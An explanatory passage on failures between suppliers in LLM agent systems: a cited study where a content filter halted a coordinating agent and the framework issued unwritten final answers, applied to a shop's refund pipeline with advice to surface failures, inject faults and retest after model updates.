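Failures can also arise between two suppliers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 58 failed runs of one agent system and found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of them. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labeled the runs blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of the 25.

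A filter might reject an email that describes a burn from the broken kettle, and the framework might then fill in a default decision. The payment service would receive a valid record that no model had produced. The framework should report the failure instead, and the shop can test this by making each supplier's component fail on purpose.

The shop also has to repeat its tests when a supplier changes something. A new version of the first model may misread different emails, so the old miss rates no longer apply. The rule that a refund goes only to the card used for the purchase doesn't depend on the model, so it still applies after the update.
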